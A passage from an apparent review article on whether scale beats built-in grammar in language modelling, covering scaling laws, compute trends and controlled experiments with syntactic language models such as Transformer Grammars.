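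Take the made-up corpus from IBM's trigram formula, in which "ship the order" made up 5 of the 20 occurrences of "ship the", "ship the piano" never occurred, and "the piano" made up 50 of the 50,000 occurrences of "the". The scores are:

- "order" after "ship the": 5/20 = 0.25
- "piano" after "ship the": 0.4 × 50/50,000 = 0.0004

The scores for all possible next words no longer add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. In a patent application of the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) give the practical advantage that a machine can calculate the score directly from the frequencies, without normalisation. As the training text grew, the quality of the crude method approached that of Kneser-Ney smoothing. Brants and Xu (2009), in *Distributed Language Models*, report that at 2 trillion tokens translation was still improving by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of the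 training text.

Smoothing is an assumption about sequences missing from the training data, so it naturally matters less when the data covers more sequences. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) shows the same trend in Google's search queries. It compares the perplexities of Kneser-Ney smoothing, Katz smoothing, which is older and simpler, and a recurrent neural network, the family to which LSTMs belong.

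| Model | 10 billion words | 100 billion words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz 6-gram | 123.9 | 92.7 | −25% |
| Kneser-Ney 6-gram | 114.5 | 87.9 | −23% |
| Recurrent network, 4.1 billion parameters | 111.1 | 101.0 | −9% |

The advantage of the better smoothing method shrank from 9.4 points to 4.8. The neural network fell from first place to last even though it makes the weakest assumptions about language, probably because of its size. An n-gram table grows automatically as new sequences appear, and the Katz model went from 3.2 billion entries to 19.6 billion. The network had 4.1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) in both runs. A general method therefore has to grow along with its data, or it stops improving, as a grammar does.

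More training text does not always produce a better model. Chelba found that a trigram model trained on a longer history of American search queries had a higher, and therefore worse, perplexity (132) than one trained only on recent months (121), though the two vocabularies differed slightly. Changes in what people search for may explain the difference.

Saphra and colleagues report that in the n-gram period, researchers working with small corpora often got better translations by using linguistic structure, and Google would then test such methods at industrial scale. Google's statistical system was still a lookup table of phrases when it was retired. This is what we would expect if the learning curves crossed, with phrase-based models overtaking grammar-based ones as data grew. But a company's choice of product is weak evidence, and only direct comparisons of the two kinds of model on the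 same text, at increasing scale, can settle the question.

### Scaling laws

For neural networks, researchers have fitted formulas to the curves. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes at OpenAI and measured their loss, L, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the total computation C:

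L = (N₀/N)^0.076

L = (D₀/D)^0.095

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants. The first formula applies when data is plentiful, the second when parameters are plentiful, and the third when developers divide their computation well between the two. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Because the exponents are small, the loss falls very slowly. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a fall of 5%. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the computation.

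Kaplan and colleagues also found that details such as a network's width and depth made little difference over a wide range, so a model's size mattered much more than its shape. This fits Sutton's argument, but all their main models were transformers. The formulas describe how one general method improves, but they can't show that it beats a method with more built-in grammar, because the experiment included no such method.

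A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to split it between a bigger model and more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing model size N as C^0.73 and the amount of text D as C^0.27, where C is computation. With ten times the computation, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3's developers followed this advice.

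Two years later DeepMind reached a different answer. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains that the second term is the error from approximating the real source of the text with a network of only N parameters. E is what would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, and the third term is the error from limited data. These are the same parts as in the invented example, with one important difference. The approximation error of a neural network shrinks when someone pays for a larger network, while a hand-written grammar improves only when someone rewrites it.

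To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Putting the two models into the formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Error from size | Error from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

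Most of Gopher's avoidable error came from training on too little text. Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, beat it on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU. The new rule was that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, so ten times the computation means about 3.2 times as much of each. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens for every parameter.

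Later work traced most of the disagreement between the two groups to training details, such as the length of the warm-up and how carefully the researchers tuned the settings at each size. DeepMind's fit has problems too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data and argued that the published margins of error were far too narrow, since they would have required over 600,000 training runs. Its refitted formula puts the floor, E, at about 1.8 instead of 1.69. That is a large change for estimating the limits of the method, because Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 0.25 above the old floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating such a law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ from one range of sizes to another.

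### Spending four times the computation

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google tested Sutton's idea while developing T5, a transformer that treats every task as turning one text into another. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), they cite the bitter lesson and ask how someone should use four times as much computation. They started from a model with about 220 million parameters and compared several options on tests that included SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and English-to-German translation, scored with BLEU.

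| Use of the computation | SuperGLUE | BLEU, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.4 | 27.0 |
| Train four times as long | 74.7 | 27.1 |
| Twice the size, twice as long | 77.2 | 27.5 |
| Four times the size | 78.0 | 27.5 |
| Average four separately trained models | 71.7 | 28.1 |

Every option helped, and a bigger model usually helped more than longer training, but the best choice depended on the task. Averaging four models was the best option for translation but barely helped on SuperGLUE. None of the options involved linguistics, so the comparison shows that more computation can improve results in several ways, but not whether it helps more than grammar would.

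Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), also at Google, examined the role of assumptions more directly in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained ten types of network, including ordinary transformers, networks built on convolution and versions with kinds of attention that need less computation, at sizes from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The types improved at different rates, and the best one at one size was often not the best at another. The ordinary transformer did not always perform best for a given amount of computation, but it scaled most reliably.

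Anyone who chooses an architecture from small experiments therefore risks the same mistake as the researcher who stops at 16 million words. The test is limited as evidence for Sutton's argument, however, because the ten designs differed in how they moved information between positions in a text, and none contained a parse tree.

### Deriving the slope from the text

The formulas so far are fits, which describe how quickly the loss falls but not why it falls at that rate. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the exponent for training data from two measurements of the text itself.

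The first measurement is how much a longer context helps predict the next token. Each extra token of context helps less, and the uncertainty that a longer context could still remove shrinks as n^−γ, where n is the number of previous tokens already known. The second measurement is how strongly tokens n places apart depend on each other, and this dependence shrinks as n^−β.

A model can learn a dependency only if it stands out from chance. In a corpus of P tokens, the random error in the counts is roughly 1/√P, so a dependency n places back becomes visible when

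n^−β > P^−1/2, which means n < P^(1/(2β))

The right-hand side is the furthest distance at which the model can make use of earlier tokens. Putting it in place of n in the first measurement gives

loss above the floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88. Ten times as much text lets a model use context from 3.7 times as far back. The exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185, so the loss above the floor falls by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles the exponent is 0.141, and the same increase in text lowers the loss above the floor by about 28%.

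Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style transformers and compared their learning curves with the prediction. The measured and predicted curves agreed within their uncertainties for up to 10 of the first 12 points on the stories and for all 8 on Wikipedia. The theory had no adjustable parameters, so the match is more impressive than if the curve had been fitted to the data.

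The calculation assumes that the model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, so that it is limited mainly by how far back in the text it can reach. Deep networks seem to meet this assumption. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that n-gram models and shallow networks do not, because the number of possible contexts grows explosively with context length. If they are right, the learning curves of designs that meet the assumption have the same slope on the same text and differ only by a constant factor. Improving a transformer's design would then have the same effect as multiplying its training data by a fixed amount, which a competitor could match by collecting more text.

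But Cagnetta and colleagues also mention an exception. On simple artificial languages with a nested structure, convolutional networks learned from less data than transformers, because convolution builds in an assumption that suits such languages. They say that this may not carry over to real languages. Still, some assumption, possibly one about structure, might make the curve steeper, as in the last column of the invented table.

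Their tests were also small, covering distances of a few tens of tokens, enough for the syntax of a few sentences. The largest models learn from trillions of tokens and accept contexts of over 100,000 tokens.

### The hardware lottery

How much a method improves with more computation depends on the computer as well as the method. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

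Neural networks are her main example. Most of the necessary ideas existed by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each connection, but most researchers didn't take deep networks seriously for about three decades. Ordinary processors handle instructions more or less one after another and spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. Training a network is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, and GPUs, originally made for video games, are good at this because they can do many simple operations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

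Before that, the lottery had favoured rule-based systems. LISP and Prolog, the main programming languages of artificial intelligence until the 1990s, were well suited to logical rules and awkward for neural networks. Hooker argues that this partly explains why rule-based systems stayed popular for so long. Her argument suggests that researchers did not keep using them merely out of attachment to their own expertise.

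Grammar-based models are poorly suited to current hardware. Parse trees differ in shape from sentence to sentence, so a network that combines words along the tree must follow different steps for each one, while a GPU is fastest when it performs the same steps on many sentences at once. Some of the extra computing time that puts grammar-based models at a disadvantage could therefore be due to the chips. Hooker describes a similar case in computer vision. Capsule networks, which are designed to represent how the parts of an object fit together, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs.

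Specialised chips make it harder for an unusual idea to catch up. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the industry could keep building for transformers and neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one token at a time.

Sutton presents the winning methods as those that make good use of computation in general, but researchers have only ever had particular machines. This objection has limits. The n-gram results came from ordinary processors, and there too the plainer methods did relatively better as the amount of text grew. And chip designers chose to speed up neural networks because the networks were already working.

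### More computation or better algorithms?

Since 2012 developers have both used more computation and found better ways to use it. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to measure the second effect in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). From more than 200 published results on two standard texts between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the computation needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate a training run that cost a million dollars in one year would cost about $350,000 the next, even if chips did not improve. But they attributed between 60% and 95% of the progress to the growth in computation.

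Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the total gain in efficiency over the same years, about 22,000-fold, to particular inventions. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from the published literature brought the total to under a hundredfold. Most of the missing gain came from the change from LSTMs to transformers. They found it only by comparing the two at several scales, because the transformer's advantage grows with computation.

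Suppose an old method needs C units of computation to reach some level of quality and a new one needs only C^0.8. If C is 100,000, the new method needs 10,000 and saves a factor of ten. If C is 10 billion, it needs 100 million and saves a factor of a hundred. The share of progress caused by the new method therefore depends on how much computation is used. The transformer, for example, became valuable because of large computers, but it also made them worth buying.

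More recently, Patel and Han measured gains from better data and better models between 2019 and 2025 that multiply to about 44-fold, a doubling roughly every 13 months. That is slower than Ho's estimate, but if efficiency gains grow with scale, measurements on their small models will be too low.

A further complication is that people use computation to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The evidence does support one part of Sutton's account, however. The most valuable algorithmic change on record was a general one, and it was valuable because it scaled well.

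### The price of computation

Sutton's premise depends on the price of computation. Thompson and colleagues found that added computation improves results slowly in other fields, as it does in chess. In weather forecasting, for instance, ten times the computation improves a three-day forecast by about a third of a degree. Repeated tenfold increases are affordable only if the price falls about as fast, so Thompson and colleagues think progress in many fields will slow as Moore's law fades.

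Hooker wrote in 2020 that the end of Moore's law meant more computation was no longer guaranteed. Developing a new chip took two or three years and cost $30 million to $80 million, and a factory to make it cost about $7 billion. Since then, specialised chips have continued to make the arithmetic that neural networks need cheaper, with performance per dollar doubling every two to two and a half years.

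Demand for computation has grown much faster than its price has fallen. Saphra and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used in large language models was doubling in less than a year. If it doubles every year while the price of computation halves every two, in ten years computation grows about 1,000-fold, the price falls 32-fold and spending has to rise 32-fold. Actual spending has risen faster. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that pace, it would pass a billion dollars by 2027.

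In 2026, the premise holds in a weaker form than Sutton stated. The largest developers still get far more computation over the course of a research project, but much of the increase comes from bigger budgets, which can't grow faster than the economy forever. Smaller laboratories depend more on the falling price of computation. The history of machine translation is encouraging for them, because Google's advantage in n-gram models lasted until 2013, when an academic group with modest hardware and an efficient program called KenLM clearly won the annual competition for translating into English.

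Progress depends on text as well as computation, because the curves of Banko and Brill, Hoffmann and Cagnetta keep falling only with more text. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have very little, so they are to the left of the crossing point, where a good assumption helps most. Saphra and colleagues expect that as computing gets cheaper, even English text will become scarce relative to computation.

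## Controlled experiments: the same text with and without grammar

Researchers can test whether built-in grammar helps by training two models on the same text, giving parse trees to only one, and keeping the models otherwise as similar as possible. Several groups have run such experiments since 2015, first on tasks such as judging film reviews and later on language models. The largest dates from October 2026.

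### Networks that combine words along a parse tree

A recursive network turns a sentence into a vector by joining neighbouring words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, in the order that a parse tree gives. Li, Luong and colleagues (2015), in *When Are Tree Structures Necessary for Deep Learning of Representations?*, use the example "the food is delicious". The network joins "the" with "food" and "is" with "delicious", and then joins the two phrases. Every step uses the same formula:

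phrase = f(W × left part + V × right part)

W and V are grids of numbers that the network learns, and f squashes each result into a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. In a toy example, each word is a single number: 0.1 for "the", 0.4 for "food", 0 for "is" and 2 for "delicious". W is 0.5, V is 1, and f is the hyperbolic tangent, a common choice.

- "the food": f(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.422
- "is delicious": f(0.5 × 0 + 2) = 0.964
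- the whole sentence: f(0.5 × 0.422 + 0.964) = 0.826

A simple recurrent network uses the same formula but always joins the next word to everything before it. It adds "is" to "the food" and then adds "delicious", which gives 0.971. The two networks differ only in the order of joining, so comparing them tests the effect of the tree and little else. The tree should help most when related words are far apart in the sentence but close together in the tree.

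Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, built a tree version of the LSTM. An ordinary LSTM carries a memory from word to word, and a "gate" between 0 and 1 controls how much of it survives each step. A Tree-LSTM has a separate gate for each part of a phrase:

memory of phrase = new information + (gate 1 × memory of part 1) + (gate 2 × memory of part 2)

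In "the plot was dreadful", the network could learn to set the gate for "the plot" to 0.1 and the gate for "was dreadful" to 0.9, so that the judgement outweighs the subject. An ordinary LSTM is a Tree-LSTM in which every phrase has one earlier part.

Tai and colleagues gave the competing networks nearly equal numbers of parameters. The Tree-LSTM classified the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale with 51.0% accuracy, against 49.1% for the best sequential LSTM, which read each sentence in both directions. In telling positive reviews from negative ones, they scored 88.0% and 87.5%. The Tree-LSTM was also slightly better at predicting people's ratings of how similar two sentences were. These gains are small given that sentiment scores for the same design varied by about 0.3 to 1.3 points between runs.

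Li and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They trained each network 20 times on film reviews, and the Tree-LSTM scored 50.4% against 49.8% for a two-way sequential LSTM. They also tried cutting each sentence at its punctuation instead of parsing it, then processing the pieces separately and joining the results. This takes much less computation and scored 50.7%. They suggest that cutting helps by shortening the path from the final prediction back to each word. In "simple as the plot was, i still like it a lot", the training signal takes 12 steps to reach "simple" in an ordinary sequential network but only 8 after the cut.

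Trees clearly helped on one of their tasks, naming the relation between two nouns, such as "apartment" and "kitchen" in "My apartment has a pretty large kitchen". The Tree-LSTM scored 76.7%, against 75.2% for the two-way sequential LSTM and 74.0% for one that read only left to right. The two-way LSTM did at least as well as the Tree-LSTM at matching questions to answers and at identifying how clauses relate to one another. Li and colleagues used small, simple networks and trained them all in the same way, which may not have suited every design. Their results still suggest that a parse tree is mainly useful for connecting distant words, which attention also does without a parser.

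### Networks that find their own trees

Linguists' trees might be the wrong ones for a neural network. Several groups therefore trained networks to produce their own trees, and some of these networks outperformed ones that used a parser. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, rebuilt two of these networks and examined the trees they produced. They trained the networks on nearly a million sentence pairs to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracy on the harder of two test sets, for the best of five runs.

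| Order in which the network combines words | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Left to right (LSTM) | 69.1% |
| Trees from a parser | 68.2% |
| Evenly balanced trees, ignoring grammar | 68.2% |
| Random trees | 68.0% |
| Trees that the network chose | 69.5% |

Random trees worked nearly as well as a parser's. One reason is that all the tree networks in this table first passed the words through a small sequential network. When Williams and colleagues removed it, the parser's trees scored 67.6% and the random ones 66.2%. The parse therefore contained useful information, but reading the words in order supplied about as much.

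The best network's own trees matched those in the Penn Treebank less closely than random trees did, with an average F1 score of 19.0 against 21.3. Two runs of the same network often produced different trees for the same sentence, and the network tended to group the first two words of a sentence as a phrase even when they did not form one, as in "Kings frequently". The other network learned to add one word at a time from the left, which made it roughly equivalent to an ordinary sequential network.

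*Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (Ginn, 2024) found a similar result with a transformer. In a Tree Transformer, a word can exchange information only with words in the same phrase. The network predicts where the phrases are, and they grow with each layer until one covers the whole sentence. Ginn trained a version about the size of BERT on 51 million tokens of books and Wikipedia. The lowest layer gave almost every pair of neighbouring words a 50% chance of belonging together, and the next two layers raised this to 75% and 87.5%. The model hardly distinguished between pairs, and from the fourth layer upwards it behaved like an ordinary transformer.

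Ginn could still extract trees from the small differences that remained. In 93% of 5,550 test parses, the network joined a word like "the" to its noun before joining the noun to the verb, as a linguist would. But in 82% of 12,000 parses with an adjective, it joined "the" to the adjective first, whereas most linguists would group "happy dog" and then add "the". The network was only slightly better than ordinary transformers at spotting grammatical errors. It was trained on very little text by the standards of 2024, so a larger run might have produced clearer trees. These results are evidence against forcing a network to combine words in a tree. Another way to teach a network about trees is to make it predict them.

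### A language model that writes brackets

A syntactic language model predicts the parse tree as part of the text. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, illustrate this with "Cats chase mice", which becomes

(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)

The brackets work like those of Vinyals and colleagues, though a fuller tree would also mark "Cats" and "mice" as noun phrases. The model generates seven tokens instead of three. It opens the sentence, writes "Cats", opens a verb phrase, writes "chase" and "mice", closes the verb phrase and closes the sentence. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including the brackets. Once it has opened a verb phrase, a verb becomes much more likely, so the brackets can help it predict the words.

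The product of the seven probabilities is the probability of the sentence together with that tree. The probability of the sentence alone is the sum of these products over all its possible trees. "I saw the man with the telescope" has two sensible trees, depending on who has the telescope. If a model gives them probabilities of 3 × 10^-12 and 1 × 10^-12, the sentence has a probability of at least 4 × 10^-12. The number of possible trees is unlimited, so researchers usually add up only the 300 or so that a separate parser ranks as most likely. This underestimates the sentence's probability, so the published perplexities of syntactic models are slightly too high.

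Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, combined this kind of generation with recursive composition. At each step, their model opens a phrase, writes a word, or closes a phrase. When it closes "The hungry cat", a small network reads the phrase's label and three words in both directions and replaces them with a single vector, which the model then treats as one unit. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the whole subject would already be one unit when the model chose "are".

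Dyer and colleagues trained their model on the roughly 40,000 hand-parsed sentences of the Penn Treebank. Its perplexity was 105.2, against 113.4 for an LSTM and 169.3 for a five-word n-gram model. In Chinese the gap was larger, at 148.5 against 207.3 for the LSTM. These are corrected figures, because a bug in the original program replaced the last part of every phrase with a copy of the phrase's label, so "the hungry cat" lost the word "cat". Fixing the bug improved the Chinese perplexity from 171.9 to 148.5 but made the English one slightly worse, from 102.4 to 105.2. The English result is odd if the gain came from composing phrases properly, since English noun phrases often end with their main noun. The model also kept a separate record of every word it had written, which may have made up for the missing ones.

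### Two tests of grammar

Since perplexity hardly registers mistakes in grammar, researchers also use tests that target grammar directly, mainly BLiMP and SG.

BLiMP, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020, contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs of English sentences. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review that collected BLiMP scores from 25 papers, reports that larger models and models with more training text generally do better. Median scores were above 85% for agreement but below 75% where grammar interacts with meaning, as in the rule that "ever" usually needs a negative or a question. According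 to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), scores can be skewed when the two sentences in a pair split into different numbers of tokens.

SG (syntactic generalisation) is a collection of tests by Jennifer Hu and colleagues, also from 2020. It measures surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to part of a sentence. After "The cat slept", a full stop is quite likely. After "When the cat slept", it should be very unlikely, because a main clause has to follow. If a model gives the full stop a probability of 0.25 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, the surprisals are 2 and 6.6 (using base-2 logarithms), and the model passes because the second is higher. Other SG tests cover agreement, nested clauses, and dependencies between distant words.

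### Transformer Grammars

Recurrent neural network grammars were slow to train and hard to scale up. Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, applied the idea to the transformer by restricting its attention. When the model closes a phrase, it builds a summary from the phrase's parts, and later words can attend to that summary instead of the parts. In "the blue bird sings", the word "sings" can attend to a vector for "the blue bird" but not to "bird" itself. The permitted connections can be worked out before training, so the computer can still process many positions at once.

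Sartran and colleagues compared three models of the same size. The first learned from words alone. The second learned from words and brackets with ordinary attention, so it could use the brackets or ignore them. The third, the Transformer Grammar, learned from words and brackets with restricted attention. They trained 100 copies of each on about 1 million words of the Penn Treebank and about 40 million words of other news text, and averaged the results.

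| Model | Perplexity, 1 million words | Perplexity, 40 million words (separate sentences) | Perplexity, 40 million words (whole documents) | SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 62.6 | 31.2 | 23.1 | 69.5 |
| Brackets, ordinary attention | 61.2 | 29.8 | 22.1 | 80.2 |
| Brackets, restricted attention | 61.8 | 30.3 | 26.3 | 82.5 |

Adding brackets lowered perplexity by about 2% on the small corpus and 4% on the larger one. The benefit of grammar did not shrink as the corpus grew from 1 million to 40 million words, although the model trained on the larger corpus was also about 20 times as big. The gain on SG was much larger. The Transformer Grammar, with 252 million parameters, scored 82.5, while Gopher and Chinchilla, each with at least 250 times as many parameters, scored 79.5 and 79.7. In 2022 this was a serious counterexample to the view that scale makes grammar unnecessary, at least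 for this test.

Forcing the model to use the tree worked less well. The Transformer Grammar had a higher perplexity than the model that received the brackets without being forced to follow them, and on whole documents it did worse than even the model with no brackets. Sartran and colleagues traced part of the problem to rare words and to words that had already appeared in an earlier sentence. An unusual surname often appears again later in an article, and a model that can attend to its first appearance can copy it, but the Transformer Grammar has only a summary of the phrase that contained the name.

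They also trained models on deliberately wrong trees. For "the blue bird sings", one version labelled "the" as a verb phrase and "blue bird sings" as a noun phrase. With trees like these, the model with ordinary attention had a perplexity of 38.5 on separate sentences, against 30.9 with correct trees and 32.2 with no trees. Its SG score fell from 80.2 to 57.3, below that of the words-only model. The correctness of the grammar therefore mattered, and wrong trees gave worse results than no trees.

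*Dependency Transformer Grammars* (2024) reports that all the syntactic models it compared beat the plain one on SG, but most of the phrase-based ones merely matched it on BLiMP. The paper suggests that BLiMP also tests knowledge of meaning. Models that used links between individual words, such as from a verb to its object, beat the plain one on both tests.

In 2023 Shikhar Murty and colleagues tried pushdown layers. Their network learns to predict how deeply each word sits inside unfinished phrases and uses this depth to adjust its attention, so no brackets need to be written into the text. Wang and colleagues reimplemented the method in a model with 100 million parameters and found the same trade-off. It scored higher than a plain model on BLiMP, 76.8 to 70.8, but its perplexity was much worse, 19.3 against 15.4.

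### Twelve designs, up to a billion parameters

Earlier studies of syntactic language models had mostly stopped at 300 million parameters and 15 billion tokens of training text. Wang and colleagues went up to 1 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens. They compared a plain model with 11 designs that used brackets. The 11 varied in how they wrote the syntax tree and in which earlier tokens each position could attend to.

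A transformer does a fixed amount of computation at each position, and later positions can use the results. Brackets add positions, so a model with brackets does more computation per word than a plain one and might do better for that reason alone. To control for this, Wang and colleagues inserted one or two copies of a meaningless "pause" token after each word or piece of a word. A pause gives the model an extra position for computation but no information about grammar. In another control, they kept the words in order and shuffled the brackets among them.

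| Format | How "Cats chase mice" appears | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Cats chase mice | 3 |
| Tree | (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S) | 7 |
| Tree with doubled closing brackets | (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) VP) S) S) | 9 |
| Shuffled brackets | (S VP) Cats (VP chase S) mice | 7 |
| One pause | Cats PAUSE chase PAUSE mice PAUSE | 6 |
| Two pauses | Cats PAUSE PAUSE chase PAUSE PAUSE mice PAUSE PAUSE | 9 |

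The smaller models learned from BBC News articles. All the models in the next table use ordinary attention, and perplexity is for whole documents.

| Size | Model | Perplexity | BLiMP | SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Plain | 15.4 | 70.77 | 69.80 |
| 100 million | Tree | 14.7 | 80.95 | 81.40 |
| 100 million | Two pauses | 15.1 | 72.59 | 76.97 |
| 100 million | Shuffled brackets | 17.9 | 67.77 | 76.56 |
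| 500 million | Plain | 14.0 | 72.31 | 80.88 |
| 500 million | Tree | 13.9 | 82.76 | 83.43 |
| 500 million | Two pauses | 14.0 | 72.69 | 78.18 |

At 100 million parameters the tree model did best on every measure, but the controls show that the reasons differed between tests. On BLiMP the two-pause model gained less than 2 of the tree model's 10 points, and the model with shuffled brackets did worse than the plain one, so most of the gain came from the structure itself. On SG both controls gained about 7 of the tree model's 11.6 points, so more than half of its gain did not depend on grammar. Sartran and colleagues had no pause control, so some of their large SG gain may have had the same cause.

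At 500 million parameters the gap in perplexity was only about 1%, down from 4% at 100 million. The gap on SG fell from 11.6 points to 2.6, while the gap on BLiMP stayed at about 10. The narrowing in perplexity is weak evidence that plain models catch up as they grow, because the two sizes also learned from different versions of the corpus. The 100-million models saw about 10 billion tokens, many of them in repeated copies of the same articles, whereas the 500-million models learned from a cleaned collection of 0.8 billion. Wang and colleagues also report older 500-million models trained on the repetitive corpus, where the tree model's perplexity was 16.0 against 17.3 for the plain one, a gap of 7.5%. Both did worse than the 100-million models, perhaps because the bigger networks memorised the repeated articles.

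The experiments give clearer evidence on how to supply grammar. With 500 million parameters, the fully restricted attention of Transformer Grammars gave a perplexity of 15.5, worse than the plain model's 14.0. It was also about 2.4 points worse at summarising articles, as scored by overlap with human summaries. Restricting only half the attention heads gave the lowest perplexity, 13.8, while ordinary attention with brackets gave the best summaries. Restricted attention still did well on BLiMP, but the models generally did better when they could learn how much to rely on the tree.

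### The results at a billion parameters

Wang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter versions of five designs on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then tested the models on 11 sets of questions, mostly multiple choice, covering subjects such as science, common sense and material from school and university exams.

| Model | Average on 11 tasks | BLiMP | SG |
|---|---|---|---|
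| Plain | 53.20 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| Tree | 53.56 | 81.79 | 89.95 |
| Tree with doubled closing brackets | 55.88 | 80.98 | 89.00 |
| One pause | 55.17 | 80.83 | 86.54 |
| Two pauses | 55.80 | 80.36 | 86.59 |

The SG scores here are averages over six groups of tests, so they are not directly comparable with Chinchilla's 79.7, which Sartran and colleagues averaged over 31 smaller sets.

On the 11 tasks, the version with doubled brackets beat the plain model by 2.7 points, but the two-pause model beat it by 2.6, so the gain is weak evidence that grammar helped. The two were statistically indistinguishable on nine of the tasks. The doubled-bracket version was better at BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the two-pause model was better at HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a description. Without BoolQ, the two-pause model would have had a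 slightly higher average. The simpler tree format hardly improved on the plain model overall, and it scored 7 points lower on HellaSwag.

The tree models still led on grammar, but by much less. The simple tree format beat the plain model by 1.9 points on SG and by 2.1 on BLiMP, where its lead had been about 10 at the smaller sizes. With doubled brackets, the lead over the model with two pauses was 0.6 points on BLiMP and 2.4 on SG. The BLiMP gap narrowed mostly because the plain model improved from 72 to 80 when it was made larger and trained on over 100 times as much text.

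The results on agreement, the rule behind "the keys to the cabinet are", are an example of this. SG's percentages for agreement are consistent with a set of 57 items. At 500 million parameters, the plain model got 37 right and the tree model 43. At 1 billion, the plain model got 50, the tree model 49 and the version with doubled brackets 46. A difference of one or two items is too small to be meaningful, but the tree models no longer had a visible advantage on the rule that seemed to need a tree most.

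Wang and colleagues rightly warn that their experiments do not isolate the effect of scale, because the billion-parameter models were also trained on different text with different settings. Still, the pattern is roughly what Sutton would predict, and what one would expect if the learning curves of the two kinds of model were converging. The curves have not crossed on grammar, and on other tasks the result depends on whether one compares the tree model with a plain model or with one that uses the same amount of computation.

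### The price of the brackets

The simple tree format needed about 2.4 times as many tokens as plain text, and the version with doubled brackets about 3.2 times as many, so training computation rose by at least the same factors. The pause models needed nearly as much computation, which makes the comparison between them and the bracket models fair. But a developer with that much computation could also use it to train on more plain text, and Wang and colleagues did not test a plain model trained on 2.4 times as many words. If DeepMind's scaling formula held here, that extra text would cut the error from limited data by about 22%. Without a test of such a model, it is unclear whether brackets are worth the extra computation, even to a developer who cares mainly about grammar.

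Restricting attention slows training further, because fast software for ordinary attention does not support it. In an earlier version of Wang and colleagues' system, it reduced training speed by more than a third. A mixture of free and restricted heads ran about 18 times slower than ordinary attention, though the team has since written faster code and has not repeated the measurements. Hooker's point about hardware applies to this slowdown but not to the brackets, which run on the same software as plain text.

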